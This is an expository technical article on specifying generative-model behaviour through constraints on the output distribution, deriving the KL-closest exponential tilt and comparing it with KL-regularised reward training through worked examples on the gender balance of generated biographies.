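# Specifying model behaviour by constraints on the distribution of outputs instead of rewards for single outputs

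## Judging single outputs and judging all outputs together

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data by random sampling. Developers can specify its behaviour in two ways. They can score its outputs one by one and train it to produce more of what scores well. Or they can state properties its outputs must have as a whole, such as the share of biographies that are about women, and look for the model that has those properties and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original. The second method, called distributional control, takes its mathematics from statistical physics. Researchers have used it on language models, image generators and models that design proteins.

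A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the pieces drawn. The model therefore gives a probability to every possible text x up to some maximum length, and these probabilities, which add up to 1, form its distribution. An image model does the same for pictures. Two runs on the same prompt can give different results because each is a separate draw from the same distribution. The base model is the model before anyone changes it. Its distribution is called a, and a(x) is the probability it gives to x.

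Some biases are visible only when outputs are judged together. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) studied biographies written by a version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, that had been further trained on Wikipedia biographies. Women were the subject of 7.4% of the biographies it wrote. About 19.5% were about sports figures and 1.5% were about scientists.

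Suppose a developer wants half of the biographies a model writes to be about women. Scoring each biography separately won't show whether the model does this, because a biography of a male footballer can be perfectly good even if most of the others are also about men. The imbalance only appears when the developer counts across all the biographies.

### Features, moments and constraints

To express this wish formally, the developer first needs a feature, which is a function φ that gives each output a number. Here φ(x) = 1 if biography x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. A word list or a trained classifier can assign these values. The values may also be graded, such as a classifier's score between 0 and 1.

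The moment of a feature φ under a model a is the feature's average over all the model's possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities: E_{x∼a} φ(x) = Σ_x a(x)φ(x). If the feature is always 0 or 1, the moment is the probability that the model produces an output with φ(x) = 1, which here is 0.074. A moment constraint requires a moment to equal a stated value or stay on one side of it. Here, the desired constraint on a changed model p is E_{x∼p} φ(x) = 0.5.

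Moment constraints can be pointwise or distributional. Let a second feature be 1 for texts about sports and 0 for all others, and require that its average be 1. No text can score above 1, so the average falls below the target if the model gives any probability to a text on another subject. Every output must therefore be about sports, which makes the constraint pointwise. The requirement of 0.5 is distributional, because no single biography can have that value and only the outputs taken together can satisfy or break the constraint. The notation is the same for both constraints except for the number on the right-hand side.

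A distributional constraint applies to the model's probabilities, not to each batch of outputs. If a model perfectly meets the constraint that a biography be about a woman with probability 0.5, ten biographies from it will include exactly five women only about one time in four. Checking the constraint therefore takes many samples. Even with 1,000 biographies, the sampling error in the share of women is about 1.6 percentage points.

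The constraint alone does not pick out a good model. Consider a model that knows two texts by heart, one about a woman and one about a man, and prints either with equal probability. It meets the constraint exactly and is useless. Some further condition has to keep the fluency and variety of the base model, and the usual one is closeness in KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). The divergence of p from q is

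KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)),

the average under p of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Take a model that writes about women half the time but, among the biographies of women and among those of men, keeps all relative probabilities as they were. Its divergence from the base model is 0.5 log(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.926), or about 0.65 nats. The divergence in the other direction, of the base model from the new one, is about 0.43. The measure is not symmetric, and anyone who uses it has to say which way round it runs.

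The task is then to find, among all distributions that meet the constraints, the one with the smallest KL(p‖a). The solution is the base model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the output's features. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) pose the same problem for text, image and protein models in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*. They say they measure closeness by KL divergence rather than another distance because it is tractable for several classes of generative model. That is a good computational reason, but it does not show that the model closest in this sense is the one a developer would like best.

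### Rewards for single outputs

The more familiar method uses a per-output reward, a score r(x) that depends on one output alone and may come from a rule, a classifier or a model of human ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model π to maximise the average reward E_{x∼π} r(x), by sampling outputs and raising the probability of those that score well.

No choice of scores for single biographies can make 50% the single best share of biographies about women. Let s be that share, and let R_w and R_m be the average rewards of the biographies of women and of men. The overall average reward is sR_w + (1 − s)R_m, which is linear in s. The best share is therefore 100% if R_w is larger and 0% if R_m is larger. If the two are equal, every share does equally well, including 7.4%.

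The same distinction applies to tasks that don't involve gender or values. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model put probability 0.678 on heads. Heads and tails are both legitimate results of such a flip, but the model would produce them at the wrong rates.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) state in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that distributional constraints cannot be defined where the reward is calculated for a single sequence. This looks right for plain reward maximisation, but developers have good reason not to train models that way, because a model may then forget most of what it knew. Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that learns to avoid toxic text by producing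 a single nonsensical but non-toxic sequence.

The common remedy is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the base model and maximises

E_{x∼π} r(x) − β KL(π‖a),

where the number β sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers have used variants of this objective to train language models on human feedback since at least 2019. The penalty is a property of the whole distribution, and as a function of s it is curved where the reward is straight, so the best share can now fall strictly between zero and one. The gap between the two approaches is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. Still, where the share ends up depends jointly on the size of the reward and on β, and neither number states that half of the biographies should be about women. As Korbak and colleagues remark, β has no clear meaning of its own. Someone who knows the share they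 want must work backwards to the reward that would produce it.

### Fairness, diversity and safety

It is not obvious which requirements on a model's output can be expressed as a fixed average. Fairness requirements often can, as when half of the biographies should be about women. Diversity requirements also concern the whole collection of outputs. A model that is asked a thousand times for a random number from one to ten should return each number about a hundred times, instead of nearly always returning seven. Safety requirements seem closer to requirements on single outputs. If a chatbot should never give working instructions for making a poison, or should do so in fewer than one conversation in a million, each bad output is bad by itself, and a per-output reward can penalize it. It is therefore unclear whether a limit on the average adds anything.

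Models often fail when their outputs are judged together. Smith and colleagues point to image models that cover only part of the range of their training data, and to protein models that produce certain structural elements, such as helices, at rates atypical of natural proteins. The causes they list include unbalanced training data and, less obviously, fine-tuning on preferences, which trains the model on judgements about single outputs.

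### Where the idea came from

The oldest part of the approach is the rule for choosing among distributions that share the same averages. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist E. T. Jaynes asked how to assign probabilities with only partial knowledge of a system. MIT's course chapter *Principle of Maximum Entropy* explains that the constraints are averages of one or more quantities; for a gas, the natural one is energy. Jaynes chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, H(p) = −Σ_x p(x) log p(x), because this choice assumes nothing beyond the averages.

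This is the same problem as the one about biographies, with a different starting point. If u is the uniform distribution over N possibilities, then KL(p‖u) = log N − H(p), so the distribution with the greatest entropy is the one closest to uniform. Khalifa and colleagues replace Jaynes's uniform distribution with the pretrained model. This change is essential for text because a uniform distribution over strings of words produces gibberish.

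Researchers in language processing took up constraints on averages in the 2000s, mainly to train classifiers when they had few labelled examples. McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, added a term to the training objective that scores the model's average prediction over a set of documents. An expert on the subject could then specify, for example, that at least 70% of the documents containing the word "ice" should be about ice hockey and not baseball.

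A constraint on an average can be sensible for a whole set of outputs but absurd when applied to each output separately. In *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, Mann and McCallum (2010) constrained the proportions of labels across a whole body of unlabelled data. They noted that if each document had to match the proportions separately, the classifier would give every document a 70% probability of being about hockey and a 30% probability of being about baseball, and would therefore label them all hockey.

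Posterior regularization, a related method, bounds the expected values of features of the labels a model infers. In the running example of *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010), a program tags words with their parts of speech, and the constraint is that each sentence contain at least one verb. The constraint holds only in expectation, so a tagging with no verb may keep some probability. The framework also allows constraints over an entire corpus, but *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012), which argued for constraints on whole datasets, observed that applications had mostly constrained single instances.

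Meanwhile, robotics researchers had also come to use averages, starting from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert and tries to infer the reward that the expert is pursuing. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) required only that the learner match the expert's average features, not that it recover the exact reward. For a car, these features might record collisions or time in the middle lane, and they are summed over time, with later moments counting for less. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner that matches the averages does as well as the expert, whatever the weights are. The learner can match them by choosing at random, at the start of each run, between several styles of driving, even if no single style matches the averages by itself.

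Many such mixtures match equally well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used Jaynes's principle to choose among them. They required the average features of routes, such as miles of each road type and numbers of turns, to match those in over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applied constraints on proportions to gender bias in programs that label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. In the training data, 33% of the people cooking were men, but in the program's predictions only 16% were. The paper's method kept the predicted ratio of men to women for each activity within a set margin of the ratio in the training data. Because the predicted ratio depends on the predictions for all test images, the program had to choose all the labels jointly.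 Invented biographies have no right answer for a ratio to approximate, but a photograph shows a particular person, so each label is right or wrong and the ratio serves as a check on many uncertain guesses.

Khalifa and colleagues put pointwise and distributional constraints on a pretrained language model in a single framework, to their knowledge the first with that generality for controlled text generation. They could require every text to be about sports (a pointwise constraint) and half of the texts to mention a woman (a distributional one), and their trained models moved a good part of the way toward such targets. Their claim to be first applies to the combination of the two kinds of constraint. Exponential models of whole sentences, which are closely related to the distributions they use, go back at least to work by Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu in 2001. By 2020, the base model was fluent enough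 to be worth staying close to, and the target came from what the developer wanted rather than from a measurement or an expert's example.

The literature since then is small. Smith and colleagues, who impose hundreds of constraints at once on models with up to nine billion parameters, could name only two earlier works and one concurrent one that fine-tune generative models to meet constraints on their distribution. Researchers also still use averages for the older purpose of imitating data. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), for example, fine-tunes language models so that the average features of their continuations match those of real text for each context.

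## The closest distribution that meets the constraints

Suppose a developer wants the features φ_1, …, φ_k to have the averages μ_1, …, μ_k. Write φ(x) for the list of feature values of output x, and μ for the list of targets. The problem is then to

minimise KL(p‖a) subject to E_{x∼p} φ(x) = μ,

where p may be any probability distribution over the outputs. Information theorists call the solution the I-projection of the base model a onto the set of distributions that meet the constraints. Texts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and this keeps the mathematics elementary. Assume for now that the base model gives every text some positive probability.

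### Deriving the solution

Lagrange's method handles a constraint by adding it to the objective, times an unknown number, its multiplier. With a multiplier λ_i for each feature, and one more, ν, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, the function to study is

L = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/a(x)) − λ·(Σ_x p(x)φ(x) − μ) − ν(Σ_x p(x) − 1),

where λ·φ stands for λ_1φ_1 + … + λ_kφ_k. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

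log(p(x)/a(x)) + 1 − λ·φ(x) − ν = 0.

The numbers 1 and ν are the same for every output, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ_x a(x) exp(λ·φ(x)).

This is an exponential tilt of the base model. The factor exp(λ·φ(x)) raises or lowers the probability of x according to its features, and dividing by Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Since λ·φ(x) depends only on the single output x, it can also serve as a reward.

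A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. To prove that the candidate is the minimum, Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, uses no calculus at all, only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Suppose a tilt p meets the constraints, and let c be any distribution that also meets them. From the formula for the tilt,

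log(p(x)/a(x)) = λ·φ(x) − log Z(λ).

Take the average of both sides under c. On the right, the average of φ is μ, so the result is λ·μ − log Z(λ). On the left, the average is KL(c‖a) − KL(c‖p). The right-hand side doesn't contain c, so it has the same value when c is p itself, and in that case the left-hand side is KL(p‖a). Therefore

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a).

This is called the Pythagorean identity because the divergences add like the squared side lengths of a right triangle with its right angle at p. Every other compliant distribution c is farther from the base model than p is, by exactly KL(c‖p), so p is the unique closest one.

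The useless model outputs one memorised biography of a woman half the time and one of a man the other half. If the base model gives each of these texts a probability of e^−100, the useless model's divergence from the base model is about 99.3 nats. The closest compliant distribution diverges by only 0.65 nats. The difference of 98.7 nats measures how much variety the useless model has lost beyond what the constraint required.

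### Finding the multipliers

The tilt has the right form for any λ, but it meets the constraints only for the right one. To find it, maximise

g(λ) = λ·μ − log Z(λ).

The slope of g in the direction of λ_i is μ_i minus the average of φ_i under the current tilt. If a feature is still too rare, the slope is positive and λ_i should go up. The curvature of g is minus the covariance of the features, so g is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and any procedure that keeps climbing will reach it. The slope there is zero, so the constraints hold. Maximizing g is called the dual of the original problem. It replaces a search over the probabilities of all possible texts with a search over k numbers.

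The maximum of g(λ) is KL(p‖a), the smallest KL divergence from the base model that the constraints allow. For any λ and any c that meets the constraints, the same averaging argument gives KL(c‖a) = g(λ) + KL(c‖p_λ), where p_λ is the tilt with multipliers λ. The last term is never negative, so no model that meets the constraints can have a smaller divergence from the base model than g(λ), however a developer trains it.

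When the targets are averages measured on real data, maximising g fits the tilt to those data by maximum likelihood, as *The Boltzmann structure of sampling* (2026) derives. The average log-probability of the data under the tilt differs from g(λ) only by a term that doesn't depend on λ.

When the base distribution is uniform, as in Jaynes's maximum entropy, the solution is proportional to exp(λ·φ(x)). For example, a fair die has an average roll of 3.5. In the closest distribution with an average of 4.5, λ is 0.371, so each number is 1.45 times as likely as the one before it, and the probabilities of one to six are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

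### One yes-or-no feature

With a single feature that is always 0 or 1, everything has a closed form. Let A be the base model's share of outputs with φ(x) = 1. Then Z(λ) = (1 − A) + A e^λ, and the share under the tilt is A e^λ / Z(λ). Setting this equal to μ and solving for λ gives

λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A).

The multiplier is the change in the log-odds of the feature. The cost is

KL(p‖a) = μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A)),

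which is the divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability μ and the other with probability A.

The base model used by Khalifa and colleagues wrote about women in 7.4% of its biographies. Raising that share to one half requires a λ of about 2.53 and gives a KL divergence from the base model of 0.65 nats. Each biography of a woman becomes 6.76 times as likely, and every other biography 0.54 times as likely. The values for other targets, with the same base model, are as follows.

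| Target share of women | Multiplier λ | Factor for biographies of women | Factor for all others | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.53 | 6.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 4.72 | 12.2 | 0.11 | 2.03 |
| 99% | 7.12 | 13.4 | 0.011 | 2.52 |
| 100% | infinite | 13.5 | 0 | 2.60 |

Within each group, the relative probabilities of the biographies stay the same. If the base model is three times as likely to write one biography of a woman as another, that ratio holds in the new distribution. One could sample from the new distribution by tossing a fair coin to choose the group, then having the base model write biographies until one from that group appears. Each sample would take 7.3 attempts on average.

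The multiplier is hard to interpret without the base model's share. Dymetman calculates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that for a target of 90%, the multiplier is about 4.4 if the base model starts at 10%, 2.2 if it starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 90%. The multiplier is also the rate at which the KL divergence from the base model grows as the target rises. When the share of women is near one half, raising it by another percentage point adds about 0.025 nats, a hundredth of λ.

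### Targets at and beyond the edge

Some targets are impossible, such as an average of 1.2 for a feature that is always 0 or 1. With several features, the attainable targets are the weighted averages of the lists φ(x) that single outputs have, which form the convex hull of those lists. If the target lies strictly inside this region, finite multipliers exist because, whichever direction λ moves in, some output has features further in that direction than the target. log Z(λ) therefore eventually grows faster than λ·μ, and g eventually decreases. The theorem that Smith and colleagues use requires only that the target lie in the region's relative interior, which also covers features that always move together.

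Contradictory constraints have targets outside the region. Suppose someone asks for half of the biographies to be about women and 60% to be about women scientists. A distribution can satisfy either constraint alone, but not both. Let the multipliers be −t for the first feature and t for the second, with t > 0. Then λ·φ(x) is not positive for any output, so log Z(λ) is at most zero, while λ·μ is 0.1t. As t grows, g therefore rises without limit. In practice, a developer would see the multipliers keep growing without converging.

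The same symptom can appear even when the constraints are consistent. Developers have to estimate Z(λ) from samples of the base model, and reweighting a sample can't produce something the sample doesn't contain. If a feature occurs in one output in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it, and then any positive target for it looks impossible to meet. More constraints make this worse. In one simulation by Smith and colleagues, the estimate of the multipliers stopped being well defined beyond 30 constraints.

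Outputs to which the base model gives zero probability stay at zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. A distribution that gave them any probability would be infinitely far from the base model. A language model in its raw form gives every string some probability, but a common way of generating text creates zeros by excluding the least likely words at each step. Very small probabilities cause a subtler problem. If only one biography in a million were about a woman, a distribution with parity could be just 6.2 nats from the base model, but it would make each of those rare texts, which might well be accidents of the base model, 500,000 times as likely.

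Pointwise constraints sit exactly on the edge of the attainable region. Let the feature be 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, let A now be the base model's share of valid outputs, and set the target to 1. Every finite multiplier leaves some probability on invalid outputs, so λ has to go to infinity. In the limit, the tilt becomes the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on its output being valid:

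p*(x) = a(x)/A if x is valid, and 0 otherwise.

The relative probabilities of valid outputs don't change. For every valid output, a(x) = A p*(x), so any distribution q that produces only valid outputs has KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖p*) − log A. This is smallest when q is p*, so p* is the I-projection. The minimum divergence, −log A, is finite even though the multiplier isn't. In the example from Khalifa and colleagues, about 19.5% of the base model's biographies were about sports figures, so requiring all of them to be gives a minimum divergence of 1.63 nats.

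The finite tilts p_λ approach the filtered model p* in only one direction of the KL divergence. Dymetman proves that KL(p*‖p_λ) falls to zero as λ grows, while KL(p_λ‖p*) is infinite for every finite λ because p_λ always gives some probability to outputs that p* rules out. A training method that minimises the second divergence, with the trained model in place of p_λ, therefore starts from an infinite value.

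A target can lie on the edge without being 0 or 1. For example, requiring half of the biographies to be about women and half to be about women scientists forbids any biography of a woman who isn't a scientist. The theorem that Khalifa and colleagues take from information geometry covers these cases by multiplying the tilt by an indicator, which is 1 for outputs that at least one compliant distribution could produce and 0 for all others. The outputs that get a 1 can be hard to identify, so when some of their constraints are distributional, Khalifa and colleagues use finite multipliers, which can approximate the solution as closely as one likes.

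Constraints of the form "at least half" need little extra work. If the base model already meets the constraint, it is its own I-projection and the multiplier is zero. Otherwise the solution has exactly half, because a larger share would move it further from the base model. If a feature can take arbitrarily large values, Z(λ) may be infinite for every positive λ, and then no tilt with a positive multiplier exists.

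### Why choose this distribution?

Many distributions meet the constraints, and so far the only reason for preferring this one is that it minimises a particular measure of distance. For a single yes-or-no feature, the choice of measure hardly matters. A whole class of measures, including KL divergence in both directions, average a convex function of the ratio p(x)/a(x) over the base model. Making this ratio constant within each group never raises such an average, so the distribution with the factors 6.76 and 0.54 is closest under every measure in the class. The choice starts to matter when a feature is graded, or when several features overlap and probability can be moved between the resulting groups in more than one way.

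One argument for KL divergence involves no notion of distance. Suppose the base model writes biographies in batches of ten, and we keep only the batches with exactly five biographies of women. About one batch in 2,600 meets this condition. We select on the count alone, so the distribution of the biographies we keep depends only on the base model and the constraint. A biography picked at random from these batches is about a woman with probability one half and is otherwise typical of the base model, and its distribution is exactly the I-projection.

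With graded features, the match is exact only in the limit of large batches. For example, when two fair dice average 4.5, the first die shows a six 25% of the time. With four dice, the figure is 31%, and as the number of dice grows it approaches 34.7%, the probability of a six under the tilted die.

*Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) proves that this holds in general for independent draws, under some regularity conditions. The proof replaces the base distribution with its tilt, which multiplies the probability of a batch of n draws by exp(λ·(sum of the features))/Z(λ)^n. This factor is the same for every batch with the required average, so the relative probabilities of those batches don't change. Conditioning the tilt on that average therefore gives the same result as conditioning the base. The tilt's expected average is already the required one,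 so when the batch is large, conditioning on that average barely changes the distribution of any single draw.

Other versions of the theorem describe more than one output. Vasicek (1980), in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, showed that the frequencies in the whole batch also converge to the I-projection. Csiszar (1984), in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem*, extended the result from fixed averages to more general convex sets of distributions. Csiszar, Cover and Choi (1987), in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*, stated the version most relevant to a model that has to produce outputs one after another. Any fixed number of outputs from a very large surviving batch behave like independent draws from the I-projection. In a batch of ten the outputs are still dependent, so if the first biography is about a woman, the second is about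 a woman with probability 4/9, not 1/2.

The KL divergence also determines how unlikely a batch of outputs is to meet the constraint by luck. By Sanov's theorem, the chance for a batch of n outputs shrinks roughly like exp(−n KL(p‖a)). At 0.65 nats, each further biography roughly halves the chance, and for a batch of 100 it is about one in 10^29. Nobody could build such a model by discarding batches that fail, but the theorem describes what that procedure would produce if it were carried out perfectly. This seems the best of the arguments for a developer, because "what the base model would write if it happened to comply" is close to what most people would mean by changing nothing else.

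A second argument is based on a forecasting game. A forecaster knows only that the average of φ is μ, and has to assign a probability q(x) to every output. The score is log(q(x)/a(x)), the improvement over forecasting with the base model. If the forecaster chooses the I-projection p, the expected score is λ·μ − log Z(λ) whichever compliant distribution the outputs come from. For the biographies, this is 0.65 nats. Any other forecast has a lower expected score if the outputs come from p, so the I-projection has the best guaranteed score.

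Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give this argument for maximum entropy and trace it back at least to the mathematician Flemming Topsøe in 1979. They also show how far it depends on the logarithmic score, since other scores lead to other "closest" distributions. More importantly, the argument is for someone who is uncertain about a distribution that already exists, whereas a developer is choosing how many women the model writes about and has no opponent who might pick the worst compliant distribution.

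The same mismatch weakens the best-known axiomatic argument. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson asked which rules for updating a distribution to fit new averages are consistent, meaning that different ways of using the same information always give the same answer. They required a rule to give a single answer that does not depend on how the outcomes are labelled or measured. Separate information about two independent systems should leave them independent. Information about what happens within one group of outcomes should not affect the relative probabilities within another. Only minimising KL divergence from the starting distribution meets all these requirements.

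Most of these conditions also make sense for a specification. It would be odd if a constraint on biographies changed the relative probabilities of two recipes. But critics have long disputed whether the conditions follow from consistency alone. Grünwald and Dawid list several critics, including Jos Uffink, who argued in the 1990s that the uniqueness proofs assume too much and that reasonable assumptions allow a wider family of rules. Grünwald and Dawid also note that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities given new evidence. This conflict is a serious problem for a theory of inference, but much less so for a developer who is choosing a target and has no evidence to update on.

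### When the base model is at fault

All three arguments take the base model as given, and the main objection to the method is that staying close to the base model is only good where that model is good. The original reason for staying close was practical. Khalifa and colleagues explain that open-ended writing has no reference texts to compare against, so the pretrained model has to serve as the standard for fluency. This is a good reason to preserve the base model's grammar but a much weaker one to preserve the way it depicts women.

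Suppose 40% of the women in the base model's biographies are actresses, and the developer sets a constraint that raises the proportion of women. The I-projection keeps the figure at 40%, because it doesn't change the relative probabilities among biographies of women. Biographies of actresses therefore rise from 3% of all output to 20%.

The usual reply is that a developer who can name a fault can add a constraint against it, often with little further divergence from the base model. Suppose sports figures make up 5% of the base model's biographies of women and 20.7% of the others, which fits the overall figure of 19.5%. Requiring half of the biographies to be about women then lowers the overall share of sports figures to 12.8%, a change the developer didn't ask for. Adding a second constraint that holds the share at 19.5% raises the total divergence only from 0.647 to 0.666 nats.

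Developers can also add constraints later, as they find new faults. Khalifa and colleagues confirm this, and it follows from the Pythagorean identity. For every distribution c that meets the old constraints, KL(c‖a) and KL(c‖p) differ by the same constant. The closest distribution to p that meets both the old and the new constraints is therefore also the closest to a, so adding the constraints in two steps gives the same result as imposing them all at once.

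But each constraint added to fix one fault also changes something else. In the sports example, the second constraint restores the overall share of athletes by raising it in both groups, to 8.2% among the women and 30.8% among the others. The developer could constrain the share within each group instead, but those constraints have side effects too. Adding constraints also only fixes faults that somebody has noticed and can measure. If the base model's biographies of women are duller than its biographies of men, or contain more errors, the new model will still produce nearly seven times as many biographies of women, and the divergence will be 0.65 nats whether or not they are worse.

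## When a constraint and a reward select the same model

A per-output reward can select the same model as a moment constraint only if training includes a KL penalty. The constraint leads to an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on that output alone, much as a reward scores each output separately. With the penalty, there is always a reward that selects the same model, but nobody could find it by judging single outputs.

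### Rewards without a penalty

A reward for single texts can allow a model to write about women half the time, but it can't require it. The average reward is linear in the share of texts about women, so a share of one half can be optimal only if every other share is too. Likewise, if a model that writes about women half the time achieves the highest possible average, every text it can produce must have the top score, so a model that always produces the same one of those texts does equally well.

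*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the corresponding result for agents that act step by step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The reward determines which actions are best in each situation, and any policy that chooses only those actions is optimal. So no such reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If that policy is optimal, so is always playing rock, even though an observant opponent would beat it every time.

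A more accurate reward doesn't stop the optimal model from putting all its probability on the top-scoring texts. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. They add that we wouldn't want a model that produces only the best text, even if it really is the best. They concede that translation and summarisation may be different, since the user arguably wants one good answer. Even in those tasks, a spread of answers shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that compare several sampled answers often do better than taking the single most probable one.

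The limitation comes from scoring outputs one at a time, and scoring two together is enough to remove it. Suppose a developer draws n independent biographies, computes the share that are about women, and penalises the model by the squared distance of this share from one half. If the model writes about women with probability s, the expected penalty is

1/4 − (1 − 1/n) s(1 − s).

For n = 1, this is 1/4 for every value of s, so the developer learns nothing about s. For n = 2 or more, it is smallest only at s = 1/2, but a score for a pair of biographies is not a per-output reward.

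### Rewards with a penalty

Call the objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning J(π) = E_{x∼π} r(x) − β KL(π‖a). To find its optimum, define the distribution

p_β(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_x a(x) exp(r(x)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(p_β(x)/a(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(x) in the objective, the terms in log a(x) cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p_β).

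Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = p_β, so p_β is the unique optimum. Korbak and colleagues prove this in their first theorem, and note that a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimum without deriving it.

The optimum has the same form as the I-projection. The two are the same distribution when β is 1 and the reward is λ·φ(x), where λ is the vector of multipliers that make the constraints hold. The optimum depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r(x)/β, so a developer can raise the share of women from 7.4% to one half by giving each biography of a woman a reward of 2.53 with β = 1, or a reward of 1 with β = 0.40.

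The linearity argument fails here because the penalty makes the effective score of an output depend on the model. Written for a single output, the objective is the average of

r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)),

which falls as the model makes x more likely. At the start of training, π equals a, so biographies of women score 2.53 and the rest score 0, and it pays to write more about women. At parity, each biography of a woman is 6.76 times as likely as before. The penalty has taken 1.91 off its score, leaving 0.62. Every other biography is 0.54 times as likely as before and its score has risen to 0.62 as well. Moving probability in either direction no longer gains anything.

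Conversely, any distribution p that gives every output some probability is the optimum for the reward r(x) = β log(p(x)/a(x)). Korbak (2024) claims in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of matching a target distribution, which is strictly more general. The extra generality in the choice of target is small, because the only targets that no finite reward can produce are those that give some outputs zero probability, such as the filtered model. The larger difference is in training. Reinforcement learning with the penalty minimises reverse KL, but with an explicit target one can also minimise forward KL, which is not equivalent to maximising a reward.

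Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula for the optimum as Bayes's rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. They argue that the usual recipe succeeds because of the penalty rather than the reward maximisation, since reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Ordinary inference starts with the strength of the evidence and derives the posterior, but a constraint on a proportion reverses this order. Here the developer fixes the posterior share of women at one half, then calculates that the evidence must favour women by 12.5 to 1.

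### Who can know the size of the reward?

Smith and colleagues appear to use rewards for single sequences to define distributional constraints, so the claim by Korbak and colleagues that such rewards cannot do this now looks doubtful. For their "reward loss", Smith and colleagues estimate the multipliers from samples of the base model, treat λ·φ(x) as an ordinary reward, and fine-tune the model with a KL penalty. Each reward depends on only one output. Yet they too write that fine-tuning on a user's rewards for individual samples does not address the problem of meeting distributional constraints.

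The statements are compatible, because the reward exists but its size isn't a property of the outputs. For a yes-or-no feature, the size depends on the target share and the base model's share. Someone who compares a biography of a woman with one of a man may well think them equally good and score them equally, and the model will then stay at 7.4%. To arrive at a reward of 2.53, they would need to know what share of the base model's biographies are about women and what share the developer wants, and they can't learn either from the two texts.

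The right reward also depends on the other constraints. In the earlier example, a second constraint held the share of sports figures at 19.5% while the share of women rose to half. The reward for a sports figure is then 0.53, and the reward for a woman rises from 2.53 to 2.63, although the requirement about women hasn't changed. A developer who specifies constraints can add one without changing the others, but a developer who specifies rewards has to recalculate all of them unless the new feature doesn't interact with the old ones.

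The equivalence also requires that the trained model be able to represent the tilt, which a neural network may not be able to do. Among the models it can represent, those that meet the constraints rank the same under both methods, because each one's divergence from the tilt equals its divergence from the base model minus a constant. But reward training also considers models that break the constraints, and one of these may be closer to the tilt than any compliant model. A developer could then optimise the reward perfectly and still miss the target. Measuring the share afterwards would reveal the miss, but looking at the reward alone would not.

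### The same β for different base models

If a valid output, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, earns a reward of 1 and an invalid one earns 0, β is the reciprocal of the multiplier. The multipliers that Dymetman calculates for a target of 90% then correspond to a β of about 0.23 if the base model starts at 10% and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. If it starts at 90%, β is infinite, which means that the developer should apply no reward.

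If a developer keeps β fixed instead, the reward multiplies the odds of a valid output by exp(1/β), which is about 9 for β = 0.45 and about 81 for β = 0.23. The shares below use the unrounded values of β.

| Valid outputs of the base model | β needed for 90% | Valid outputs with β = 0.45 | Valid outputs with β = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 90% | infinite | 98.8% | 99.9% |

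With β = 0.45, then, the same training objective corresponds to a target validity of anything from 50% to 98.8%, depending on the base model. Dymetman concludes that experiments which hold β fixed across base models mix up the target validity with the strength of the base model.

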